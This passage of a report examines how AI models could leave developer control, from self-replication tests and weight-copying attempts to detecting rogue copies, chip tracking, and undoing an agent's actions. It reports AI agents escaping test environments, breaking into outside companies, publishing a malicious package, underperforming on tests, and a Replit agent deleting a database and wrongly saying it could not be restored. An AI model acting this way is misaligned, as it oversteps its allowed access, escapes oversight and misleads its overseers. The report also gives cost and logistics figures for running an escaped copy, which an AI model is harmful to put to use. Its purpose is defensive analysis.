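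A rival can also imitate a model without taking its weights, by querying it millions of times and training another model on the answers. The new model may behave much like the original, but it has its own weights, so a data-transfer limit sized for a terabyte file wouldn't prevent this and a search for stolen copies wouldn't find it.

### What a model would have to do by itself

To leave the developer's control on its own, a model would have to reach its weights, move them, obtain computing power and keep running. The wholesaler's agent can't simply copy its weights, because its control program reaches the provider only through the gateway. But an agent that helps the developer's own researchers by launching training runs or testing new versions may already have permission to read weights.

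The arithmetic above then applies to moving the weights. A model has to send them over the network, whereas a human thief could also carry them out on a drive.

For the third stage, a runaway copy needs something like the eight chips with 141 gigabytes each. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, that costs $576 a day, and the cloud company will want proof of identity and a means of payment. Mistral charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output from Large 4. At that price, a copy that earned its rent legally would have to sell about 3,200 tokens a second around the clock. Fraud or a hijacked machine would be cheaper, but both give somebody a reason to investigate.

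To stay in operation, a model that copies itself has to pay its hosting bills, restart after faults and move when a host closes its account. A person who steals weights has to do the same to keep the model running, but can use a real name and bank account.

### Tests of the ability

RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations built by the UK AI Security Institute, covers these stages separately. Its tasks include passing financial firms' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute runs them in a sealed environment, simulating the banks and cloud companies where possible, so a model that succeeds does not make real purchases or copy itself outside the test.

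The UK AI Security Institute tracked results on 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at simplified tasks that involved obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access to them. The institute concluded that models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

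The original RepliBench paper, from April 2025, used a more generous measure, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on only about 7% of its attempts at a task has a 50% chance of passing it this way. By this measure, the best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations. Which measure matters depends on whether a failed attempt leads to the model's detection.

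How to combine the stages depends on the same question. If a model completed each of the four 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts. (This is only an illustration, because the institute's 60% is an average over tasks.) If it completed each of the last two only 30% of the time, it would complete all four in at most 9% of attempts, however well it did at the first two. But a developer may run thousands of agents at once. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, 1,200 independent attempts would have a 70% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because agents running on the same model tend to fail at the same barrier, and one clumsy attempt may alert the staff to all the others. Still, a low success rate per attempt is much less reassuring if the company doesn't investigate its alerts.

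The tests can make models look more capable than they are because they are simpler than real conditions. The institute says its tests may also underestimate what models can do, since it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't always give them as much computing power as they could use. A model might also deliberately underperform. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. The institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none, but the search would have missed a model that underperformed without writing about it. In a few cases, a model noticed the test and behaved differently.

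A model that can't do RepliBench's tasks separately almost certainly can't do them all in a row, but one that can may still fail at the full sequence. The benchmark is therefore better at ruling out self-replication than at confirming it, and at a 60% success rate it no longer rules out much.

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University made a more dramatic claim in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They told two open models to replicate themselves and counted a success when a separate, working copy was running. Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen 2.5 in nine of ten. But the models had access to their own weights and made the copy on the same machine. They didn't have to get past security around the weights, transfer them over a slow connection or pass a cloud company's identity check. The experiment shows that the models could install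 a working copy when everything else was in place, a useful finding but a much smaller one than the title suggests.

All these results are from 2025 or before, and the institute's remark about real conditions is no longer a reliable description of current models. In July 2026 the agents that broke into Hugging Face took over a stranger's rented machine as a base and rebuilt their access when defenders cut it off. Both skills belong to the later stages, where the 2025 models were weakest, and the agents used them against real companies. They were still well short of setting up a copy, because an ordinary rented server can't hold a trillion-parameter model.

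### Tests of the inclination

RepliBench tests models on tasks they are instructed to do, so it measures only whether a model could copy itself. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously.

Other tests check whether a model will try to copy itself when given a reason and an opportunity. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), which reports the model's safety tests, describes one by the evaluation group Apollo Research. The model came across a memo that said its developers were about to replace it. In 2% of cases, it tried to overwrite the new model with what appeared to be its own weights. The file was a dummy, and the model's instructions were to pursue its goal at all costs.

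Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports similar behavior. In a few invented scenarios, the model tried to copy its weights to an outside server, for example when it believed it was about to be retrained for clearly harmful purposes. It did so rarely, but more readily when the scenario implied that it had already escaped and only had to continue.

Such contrived scenarios are weak evidence of how often a model would try this in ordinary work. A model that tries it in 2% of staged runs might never try it elsewhere. Whatever the rate, the precautions that keep people from taking the weights also work against a model. The main extra precaution is to deny agents permission to read the weights unless they need it.

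### When the agent gets out and the weights stay

News reports often say that a model has "escaped" when an agent has left its test environment. This threatens the developer's power to shut the model down far less than a loss of the weights would. In a test described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a tester asked an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did, gaining wide access to the internet, and then posted details of its success on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic pointed out that the weights were on a separate system and that the model had shown no ability to reach them.

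In July, the agents at OpenAI went further and entered another company's servers, but no published account mentions the research model's weights leaving OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore still stop those agents by shutting off inference, which would not have stopped a copy of the model running outside the company.

An escaped agent doesn't need its own weights if it can continue with an open model, which anyone can download. It could download Mistral Large 4 in 14 minutes over a fast connection, and a limit on data leaving the developer's network wouldn't slow it down, because the file would come from Hugging Face. It would then face only the last two stages, finding eight suitable chips and keeping them. The replacement model would have the agent's notes, but it might be weaker, and it might refuse to continue after reading them. It would be less likely to refuse if somebody had already removed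 its safeguards.

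## Finding and stopping copies that have left

Once a copy of a model is running on someone else's machine, the developer can stop it only with help from whoever controls the server, the account, the network connection or the chips. None of them can act until someone identifies what they need to stop. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the U.S. president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack, because the answer shaped the international response.

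Suppose a thief steals a company's model weights and runs them on a rented server. The company can send the suspect service some unusual prompts and compare the answers with its own model's. A close match justifies an investigation but doesn't prove theft, since a rival may have trained an imitation on the model's answers. Compressing a stolen model or training it further can also disguise it.

### Servers, customers and accounts

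The company would usually complain first to the host, the firm that owns the server. Public registers show which firm holds an internet address, and a host can suspend a machine within minutes once it believes the complaint. The company can help the host check by supplying a checksum, a short code computed from a file. But the checksum changes if the thief alters a single byte, so a compressed copy won't match. The host also can't search a disk that the customer has encrypted, and some hosts attract criminals by ignoring complaints.

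A cooperative host should freeze the machine instead of wiping it, because its memory and login records may show where the thief has sent other copies. The host's customer may also be a victim, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents worked from a machine they had hijacked.

Each takedown warns the thief, who may then move the remaining copies, so it is better to find them all first and have every host act in the same hour. But the copies keep doing damage while the company searches. A few days' wait may be worthwhile if a copy is sending spam, but not if it is breaking into a hospital.

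Cloud companies might find unreported copies by checking who rents large amounts of computing power, but the threshold is hard to set. SB 1047's duty on cluster operators started at 10²⁶ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an eight-chip server would take about a thousand years to reach that total. A threshold low enough to flag that server would also flag many ordinary businesses.

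Congress is also considering controls on rented computing power to limit China's access to AI chips. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate rentals of overseas computing power, which some Chinese companies use instead of buying chips. A department rule of November 2026 was a first step towards keeping Chinese companies off clusters that can train advanced models, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A thief who rented only a small server and held a passport from an unrestricted country would probably get past both measures, though better customer records would help investigators afterwards.

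If a copy runs on hijacked accounts, the account owners can revoke the passwords and keys. They need to replace every credential the intruder could have read, even those it hasn't used yet. OpenAI's agents, for example, picked up keys that earlier agents had left behind. Revoking credentials doesn't stop a thief who runs the copy on an account they opened and pay for themselves.

Police can seize a machine whose owner won't cooperate, but they need its physical location and usually a court order. If the machine is abroad, they also need another state's help, which can take months. They can stop a copy spread over many homes without seizing every machine. In the earlier example of 93 volunteers, three machines held each part of the model, so seizing all three that held the same part would stop the model until somebody else with that part joined the network.

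Network operators can block traffic to a server they cannot reach physically. The thief can respond by changing address or sending traffic through an intermediary, and blocking a shared address also cuts off unrelated websites. A blocked copy also keeps running. It can't attack anyone directly, but it can keep searching stolen source code for flaws until the thief finds another connection.

### Chips that report their location

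Controls built into chips could work even when the server's owner refuses to help. The U.S. Congress is close to requiring a mild form of them, intended to catch chips smuggled to China. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025) required advanced chips to have "location verification" before export. In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding a longer version to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would also accept on-site audits, or regular statements from reliable companies that they still have all their chips.

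The strictest option is a ping, in which a trusted server sends the chip a random number and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer within four milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can't speed up the signal, so they would have to extract the key from the chip to fake the chip's location.

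In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors a bill to require tracking, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-tracking software, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

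The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed agreed in early December to include it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to bring in the requirement.

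Even then, the law would not create a kill switch. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The department would learn that a chip had gone missing but would still have to find it. A ping also doesn't show what a chip is computing, so it would not expose a thief who runs the stolen model on a server rented from an honest cloud company, whose chips are where they should be.

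The requirement in Huizenga's text would not cover many existing chips. The text exempts chips in the United States and chips whose makers neither design nor market them for AI data centres, which would include home graphics cards and probably the 512-gigabyte Apple computer that can run a compressed Mistral Large 4. The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would not apply to a chip already abroad that stays with its present owner, though the department could still check where that chip is. Chips that Chinese companies make for their own market would presumably not be covered either.

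### A licence that runs out

A stronger control would make chips stop working unless their owners keep renewing a licence. James Petrie set out a version called offline licensing in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). A design of this kind could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and stores a licensing authority's public key in the firmware, the chip's built-in control software.
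2. The owner applies for a licence for that chip, good for 30 days' use, for example.
3. The authority approves the application and signs the licence with a private key that only it holds. The owner can deliver the licence on a memory stick, so the chip needn't be online.
4. The firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and that nobody has used this licence before. It then adds 30 days to a counter in protected memory.
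5. The counter runs down as the chip works. At zero, the firmware stops the chip or slows it to a crawl until the owner supplies a new licence.

To stop a stolen copy, the authority would refuse to renew the licences of the chips it runs on. With 30-day licences, that takes 15 days on average, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted only four and a half days. Daily licences would be faster, but then a fault at the authority could stop every licensed chip within a day. The authority also has to know which chips to refuse, and anyone who knows that can often get the host to switch off the server sooner. Licensing therefore helps mainly when the owner refuses to cooperate or lives in a country that won't force them to.

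Petrie thought a firmware update could add such a system to existing chips that have the right security features, apparently including Nvidia's H100. The owner would have to install the update, which a smuggler has no reason to do. He acknowledged that, without hardware changes, someone with physical access and good equipment could defeat the system.

Nvidia objects to any built-in means of disabling its chips in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It calls such controls a "gift to hackers" because one flaw could let an attacker disable many chips at once, and it notes that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use its products. It cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the U.S. government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens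 to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that an attacker who broke a tracking mechanism might locate chips in military systems or shut them down.

Nvidia's security argument is sound, although the company also has sales to protect. The argument is strongest against a secret remote command. Offline licensing needs no such command, and a rule limited to AI data centres would spare the hospital scanners. But the authority's private key would still be a single point of failure. Anyone who stole it could license any chip indefinitely, and a government that controlled it could stop another country's data centres by withholding renewals, a risk foreign buyers would notice.

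### Why one web address stopped WannaCry

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread by itself through Windows computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. On each new machine, it first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it quit. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found the address while studying the program and registered it for about $10 to track infections. New copies of the program then got an answer and quit.

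Hutchins could stop infections worldwide because every copy of WannaCry checked the same address. This didn't recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and WannaCry still ran on networks that blocked its connection to the address. Within days other people had released altered versions, at least one of which didn't include the check.

A copy of a model's weights has no such dependency. The developer could add a check to the software that runs the model, but a thief can run the weights with different software. Responders may have more success targeting whatever the copies use to work together. OpenAI's agents in July shared a message board, and a group of runaway copies might share a payment account or a server that hands out tasks. Shutting down the account or server could disrupt all the copies at once, though each could carry on alone if it had its own weights, chips and instructions.

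### Measures on a global scale

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. The paper assumes a system far beyond today's that could survive without people maintaining its machines. It considers three options: setting off nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and sending other AI programs to fight the rogue AI.

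A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would cover about 100,000 square kilometres with a strong pulse, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The effect on the AI is uncertain, because a metal-sided building without windows reduces the pulse's field to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may offer similar protection. The damage to power grids could harm people more than it harms the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

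The government could try to shut down the internet by attacking the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of that system. After about a day without the root servers, most lookups would probably fail. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Withdrawing the routes that carry traffic would be more thorough, but it would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States.

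Physically disconnecting the internet has similar limits. Cutting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and more than a thousand other exchange points would remain. All these methods would disrupt banking, public safety and industrial controls. None would remove the AI from machines it was already on, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

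The AI programs would be either "digital vermin", which multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, or hunter-killers, which find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, partly because a hunter-killer could use whole data centres. But they are speculative, and a program free enough to beat the rogue AI might itself escape control. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin their own kill switch, but he notes that the rogue AI might find it and use it against them.

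He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan together beforehand, and that prevention matters most. This is convincing for the case he chose, but we can infer little from it about ten stolen copies in known places. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better where responders can identify the targets.

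In METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which Vermeer cites, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes found no decisive barrier to rogue agents earning money, acquiring chips and spreading in large numbers. They thought such agents could hide from the authorities by using many small groups of machines.

Some of what they described has since happened. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in July 2026, and an agent can now download a trillion-parameter model instead of stealing one. But there is still no public case of self-exfiltration outside a test, or of a model paying for its own servers over a long period. Defenders are also in a better position, since chip tracking is close to becoming law.

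### How many copies remain

If responders stop nine copies out of ten, the benefit depends on what the copies were doing. Ten copies sending fraudulent emails do about ten times the damage of one, so stopping nine prevents most of the damage. But a single copy is enough to publish instructions for a weapon. The remaining copy may also multiply. If each copy takes two days to obtain a server for another, one copy becomes ten again in about a week.

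Finding every copy of a model is much harder than finding most of them. Suppose responders have a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. With ten copies, they have only a 35% chance of finding them all. With fifty, they would need a 99% chance of finding each copy to have a 60% chance of finding them all.

Responders also don't know how many copies there were. Ecologists estimate animal populations by comparing two independent searches, and responders could do the same. If one team finds 40 copies and another finds 30, with 24 on both lists, the second team found 60% of the first team's copies. Its 30 are probably about 60% of the total too, so the total would be about 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four remain.

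Two search teams can estimate the total number of copies by comparing which ones each team found, but only if every copy is about equally easy to find. Both teams will be looking for running copies, which use chips and send traffic. A copy stored on a portable drive does neither, so both teams will miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Waiting has the same limitation. Suppose responders think there is an even chance that one running copy survives, and that if it does, they have a 20% chance of detecting it in any given week. After ten weeks without a detection, the chance that it exists falls to about 10%, and after twenty to about 1%. But the wait provides no evidence about a copy stored on a disconnected drive. Nobody can prove that no copy remains, so responders have to decide how long to keep looking and what to watch for afterwards.

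### Whether the hardware would give a copy away

Anyone who wants to run a stored copy of a large model needs expensive chips that few companies make. That is the best reason for optimism about finding copies. If governments knew where all the large groups of chips were, thieves would have few places to run a stolen model.

The argument is weak for a single copy of Mistral Large 4. The eight chips it needs fit in one server, which draws about 10 kilowatts and looks like any other in a commercial data centre. A compressed version can run slowly on a computer in somebody's home.

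The hardware becomes harder to hide as the operation grows, but an attack on the scale of July's would still need fairly little of it. Suppose 700 agents each write 50 tokens a second. If one instance produces 5,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier example, seven instances on 56 chips could serve them. At $3 an hour per chip, that would cost about $4,000 a day. A thief could spread the servers over seven cloud companies so that none of them would notice an unusual customer.

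Running six hundred instances, as the hypothetical company does, takes 4,800 chips and about six megawatts, as much power as several thousand homes use. Few data centres have that much spare capacity, and their owners would want to know who was paying for it. Chip records and customer checks should therefore be good at keeping a stolen model from growing into a large service, but they are much less likely to find the single server where it might start.

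## Actions that stay done after the model is halted

If responders find and stop every copy of a model, they only prevent it from taking new actions. The effects of its past actions remain until somebody repairs them, and some of what it set up may still be running on other people's machines.

### What a halt leaves behind

Suppose the provider stops every instance after the wholesaler's agent has paid some invoices, deleted some customer records and emailed a price list to someone outside the company. Stopping the agent does not reverse these completed effects. The wholesaler may be able to get the payments back from suppliers and restore the records from a backup, but it cannot make the recipient forget the prices.

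The agent may also have set up things that keep running without the model, such as a standing order that pays a supplier every Friday or a mail server rule that forwards incoming messages. Revoking the agent's credentials won't stop these, because the bank and the mail server have already accepted the instructions. Software the agent has published and accounts it has opened elsewhere also remain.

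A halt can also leave operations half finished. If the agent paid an invoice just before the halt but had not yet marked it as paid, the invoice will still be listed as unpaid, and a person or another company's model taking over the task may pay it again.

Responders should usually start with whatever is still operating, because its damage grows while they work. To find it, they need a record of everything the agent created. It also helps if what the agent creates expires by default. For example, a standing order that lapses after a week unless a person renews it can do only a week's damage if everyone forgets about it.

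### The package that Anthropic's model published

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

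In one of these exercises, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded the package and ran it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the model itself did not reach those systems or have any information about them.

If somebody had halted Mythos 5 as soon as the package was uploaded, the 15 systems could still have installed the package, which would still have sent one company's credentials to a collection point on the internet. The model went on to use those credentials to enter the company's database and then began preparing another package, both of which a halt would have prevented. Nobody halted it, and according to Anthropic's later assessment, the run ended because the session timed out.

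PyPI stopped the package, but accounts differ on how. Anthropic said the package was available for roughly an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. The journalist Tanrıverdi, in *Forscher stoppt Späh-Software von Anthropic*, credits Kamil Mańkowski, a security researcher in Vienna who spotted the package on 18 July and reported it. In *The recent Anthropic security incident*, the same journalist, writing as Hakan (2026), checked PyPI's public change log and found that the registry had quarantined the package within 18 minutes of publication. Both accounts could be right if the researcher's report triggered an automatic quarantine and full removal came later. The log is the better evidence for when people could no longer install the package.

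The damage was small partly by luck. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. A popular package with a similar name had 778,243 downloads the same day, or about 9,700 every 18 minutes. Malicious code in a package that popular could have reached thousands of ordinary users before anyone removed it.

The rest of the clean-up took much longer than removing the package. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, five days after the package appeared, and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. On 30 July it was still helping those two repair their systems and trying to reach the third.

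In July, Anthropic reported that another model, Opus 4.7, had got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of data. The later assessment adds that the model deleted a user's account there. It also describes a fourth incident, in January, when an early version of Opus 4.6 changed an outside system's settings to make it easier to access. Anthropic's first search missed this incident, so the settings could have left the system exposed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as these.

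### Secrets that stay stolen

Removing a package doesn't recover the passwords it has already sent. In November 2026, human attackers put malicious code into Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, and published it on PyPI. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined the package after 31 minutes. The attackers still had access to Microsoft's account, so two minutes later they published a second malicious version, which lasted about eight minutes.

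TechRadar estimates that people may have downloaded the malicious versions around 150 times, but that figure seems to cover only the first 31 minutes. At the site's rate of 287 downloads an hour, the total for both versions is nearly 190. TechRadar advises anyone affected to replace every password and key on the machine and to consider rebuilding the machine from scratch, because going back to a clean version of the package doesn't stop the stolen credentials from working.

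Many owners don't revoke stolen credentials promptly. Digitec's *Trivy-Hack* describes an earlier attack, carried out by people, on several software projects. One project's malicious PyPI releases were available for only about 40 minutes. The data stolen in the whole campaign covered about 2,500 companies, and some of the credentials still worked months later.

After halting an agent, its operator still has to take down what the agent published, close the accounts it opened, and warn the owners of every credential it read. Somebody else may use the accounts if they stay open. Owners who don't know a password was stolen won't replace it, so it keeps working until the operator warns them.

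### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A software fault can do lasting damage about as fast as an attack. Knight Capital was a U.S. stockbroker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed U.S. shares. On 1 August 2012, its automatic order system went wrong while handling 212 customer orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the U.S. market regulator, found that the system sent out millions of orders in about 45 minutes. These produced more than 4 million trades. (The SEC's press release gives 4 million as the number of orders.)

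Halting the system ended the trading, but Knight still held the positions it had built up. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy later. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Other investors had also bought and sold at prices that Knight's orders had distorted.

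The cause was an incomplete update. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held a function the company had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on that function. When marked orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old function, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled and so kept sending more.

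Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Marked orders kept arriving, and now all eight servers ran the old function. Going back to the previous version is normally a sensible first step, and it would have worked if the new code had been at fault, but the staff were guessing at the cause while the system was still trading. If they had disconnected it first, a wrong guess would have delayed the fix but lost very little money. The SEC found that Knight's staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

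An automatic limit could have acted sooner than the staff. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have taken effect almost at once. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the firm. A cap on the total value of an agent's payments would work like a connected limit, taking effect even if nobody yet understood the fault.

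### Cutting the power or stopping in order

Disconnecting Knight's system at once would have been right, but an abrupt stop can itself do harm. Engineers who design machinery have dealt with this for decades. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 removes power from the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the controls bring the machine to rest, then removes it.
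- Category 2 brings the machine to rest in the same controlled way and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the risks. A robot arm without suitable brakes may drop its load if it loses power, and a heavy spinning part may stop sooner if the motor can slow it down.

Killing an instance in the middle of a task resembles a category 0 stop. This is harmless if the agent is summarising reports, but if the agent is moving a company's records from one database to another, some records may end up in both places and others in neither. In an orderly stop, the control program would refuse to start any new step, finish or cancel the current one, save the task's progress, and then cut off the model.

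The control program should do this itself, because the model may be the cause of the emergency and may not keep to an instruction to stop. Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI run with an added reminder of which systems Mythos 5 was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of the replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then.

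An orderly stop also needs a time limit, after which the control program cuts the model off whatever state the task is in. If the limit were 30 seconds, a group of agents working at the pace of the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack would take about three more actions in total. That is acceptable for most office work, but it would have been too long at Knight, where 30 seconds cost about $5 million on average.

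Stopping only part of a system can make matters worse. In the third of the incidents Anthropic reported in July, the test environment automatically shut down the machine the model was supposed to attack when that machine's 24 hours were up, but nothing stopped the agent. It went looking for its missing target and broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. In the January incident, the early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a configuration error kept the command for doing so from working. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile attacked an outsider's machine.

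Anthropic reran the model from the 24-hour case from the point where the target disappeared, with new instructions that let it end an impossible task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time. When the rerun started later, after the model had begun reasoning about whether the internet it had found was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The test covered one model in one situation, but giving a model a working way to end an impossible task takes almost no effort. Operators should also shut down the agent before they shut down the systems it is using.

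### Getting deleted data back

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a freeze in which it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway, and reported that "the rollback did work" in a post reproduced by LatestLY. The software blogger Jack Vanlightly also writes that Lemkin got his data back. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and says Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

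The deletion was reversed only because Lemkin ignored the agent's advice. Anyone cleaning up after an agent should check the backup system directly and verify the agent's account of the damage.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, which keeps an agent's mistakes away from customers' data. The company also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan, so users can discuss a change without risk to the live system.

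Rollback usually depends on snapshots, which are saved copies of a system's state at a particular moment. Restoring a snapshot undoes everything that has changed since, including other people's work. Suppose the wholesaler takes a snapshot every hour, the agent starts corrupting records at 10:20, and the bookkeeper notices at 11:50. Restoring the 11:00 snapshot brings back 40 minutes of corrupted records. Restoring the 10:00 snapshot removes the corruption but also erases 110 minutes of everyone else's work.

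The wholesaler can avoid most of that loss if its database also logs each change and who made it, because it can then restore the 10:00 snapshot and replay the staff's changes without the agent's. This requires the agent to have its own login, and it becomes difficult where staff have relied on the agent's false entries, for example by shipping goods to an address it had altered. The snapshots must also be stored where the agent can't delete them, or the same mistake could destroy both the data and the snapshots needed to recover it.

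### Undoing a task step by step

Restoring a snapshot of the wholesaler's database can't reverse a payment or an order, because those are in other companies' systems. The usual solution comes from database research. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, proposed splitting a long operation into short transactions, each paired with a compensating transaction that reverses its effect. If the fourth of five steps fails, the system runs the compensations for steps three, two and one, in that order. The fourth step needs none, because a failed database transaction leaves no changes behind.

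Compensation doesn't put the world back exactly as it was. A supplier may charge a fee for cancelling an order, and may have turned away another customer in the meantime. Some compensations will also fail. If each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of reversing all ten steps of a task is about 60%, so a person has to be ready to deal with the steps that weren't reversed.

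A halted model can't clean up after itself, and nobody would want it to if its judgement was the problem. Before the agent takes each step, the control program should record how to reverse or compensate for it, in a log that the agent can't edit. If the agent has ordered 40 cases of olive oil when it is halted, the log already contains the order number and the cancellation request. The control program should also attach a unique number to every payment. If the agent paid an invoice but didn't mark it as paid, the bank can then reject a second request with the same number.

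Patil and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to language models in *GoEX*, a prototype system for running the actions that a model proposes. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so the system should carry out the action and then let the user keep or undo it. It could undo database changes with the database's own rollback and file changes with version control. For outside web services, the model could propose the reversing request. Where an action had no good reversal, the system was to limit how much damage the action could do. The approach is weakest for outside services, where the wholesaler would need it most, because the model's proposed reversal may be as wrong as the original action.

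A later system, *STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses agents to repair faults in cloud computing systems. If a repair fails, STRATUS undoes it before trying another, so that failed attempts don't leave the service worse off. On two sets of test problems, it fixed at least one and a half times as many faults as earlier agents. The comparison covers the whole design, so undoing failed repairs may account for only part of the gain. The test systems also had no real customers, so the tests didn't cover cases where a customer reads a wrong message before the system withdraws it.

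### Where approval and delay belong

Suppose the wholesaler asks its agent to take on a new supplier and buy a first delivery. The table shows which steps the wholesaler could reverse, for how long, and what precaution would suit each.

| Step | Can the wholesaler undo it? | Sensible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Compare suppliers' quotes | Nothing to undo | None |
| Record the new supplier's bank details | Yes, until the first payment relies on them | A person confirms the details by telephone |
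| Order $12,000 of goods | Yes, until the supplier dispatches them the next morning | Save the cancellation request first |
| Send the supplier a list of customers' addresses for direct delivery | No | A person approves the list, which contains only the addresses needed |
| Pay the invoice | Yes, while the payment is waiting | Hold the payment for two hours |
| Delete the previous supplier's file | Yes, for 30 days | The agent can only move files to an archive |

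The agent should also wait until the supplier has accepted the order before sending the addresses. Otherwise, if the supplier refuses, the wholesaler will have irreversibly disclosed the addresses without getting anything in return.

A hold on payments can catch every false one if it lasts longer than people take to stop the agent. In the earlier example, the agent paid one false invoice a minute, and people took 90 minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and halt the agent. With a two-hour hold, all 90 payments would still be waiting, and the wholesaler could cancel every one. With a one-hour hold, the first 30 would already have gone out.

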